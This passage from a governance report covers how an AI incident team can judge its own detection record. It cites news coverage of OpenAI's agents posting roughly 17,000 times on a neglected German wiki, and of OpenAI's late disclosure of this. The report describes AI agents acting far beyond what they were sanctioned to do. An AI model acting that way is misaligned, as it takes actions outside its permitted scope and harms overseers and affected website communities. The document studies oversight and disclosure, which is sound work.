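The wiki incident shows why the team should record the reason it missed each signal. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a neglected German website, and that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed this. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that the incident did not clearly fit the reporting categories in the EU's code of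 practice and that, according to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. If the team missed such an incident because no rule required a report, it needs a better rule, but if it had the report and did not read it, it needs better triage.

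Percentages are unreliable when there are few signals. If a team finds two of three signals before outsiders do, its long-run success rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The team should publish the cases themselves, with dates, as far as confidentiality allows. A supervisor can also test the team by planting invented reports that share a hidden cause and seeing whether the analysts connect them. The analysts should know that this happens occasionally, and the supervisor must remove the planted reports before anyone counts the reports in the file.

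A decision should count as long as the reasons are in writing, whether the official accepts or rejects the team's advice. An outside reviewer can then read a sample of the rejections to see whether they make sense.

Adoption by other developers is the hardest to confirm. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* asks developers whether they use incident reports, including those that other organisations share. A developer that answers yes should be able to say which report it used, what it changed and when. Anthropic could do so for OpenAI's disclosure, since it began its review two days later and stopped its cyber tests the same day. The team should then ask for a test of the new safeguard, because a new monitor could still miss the next incident.
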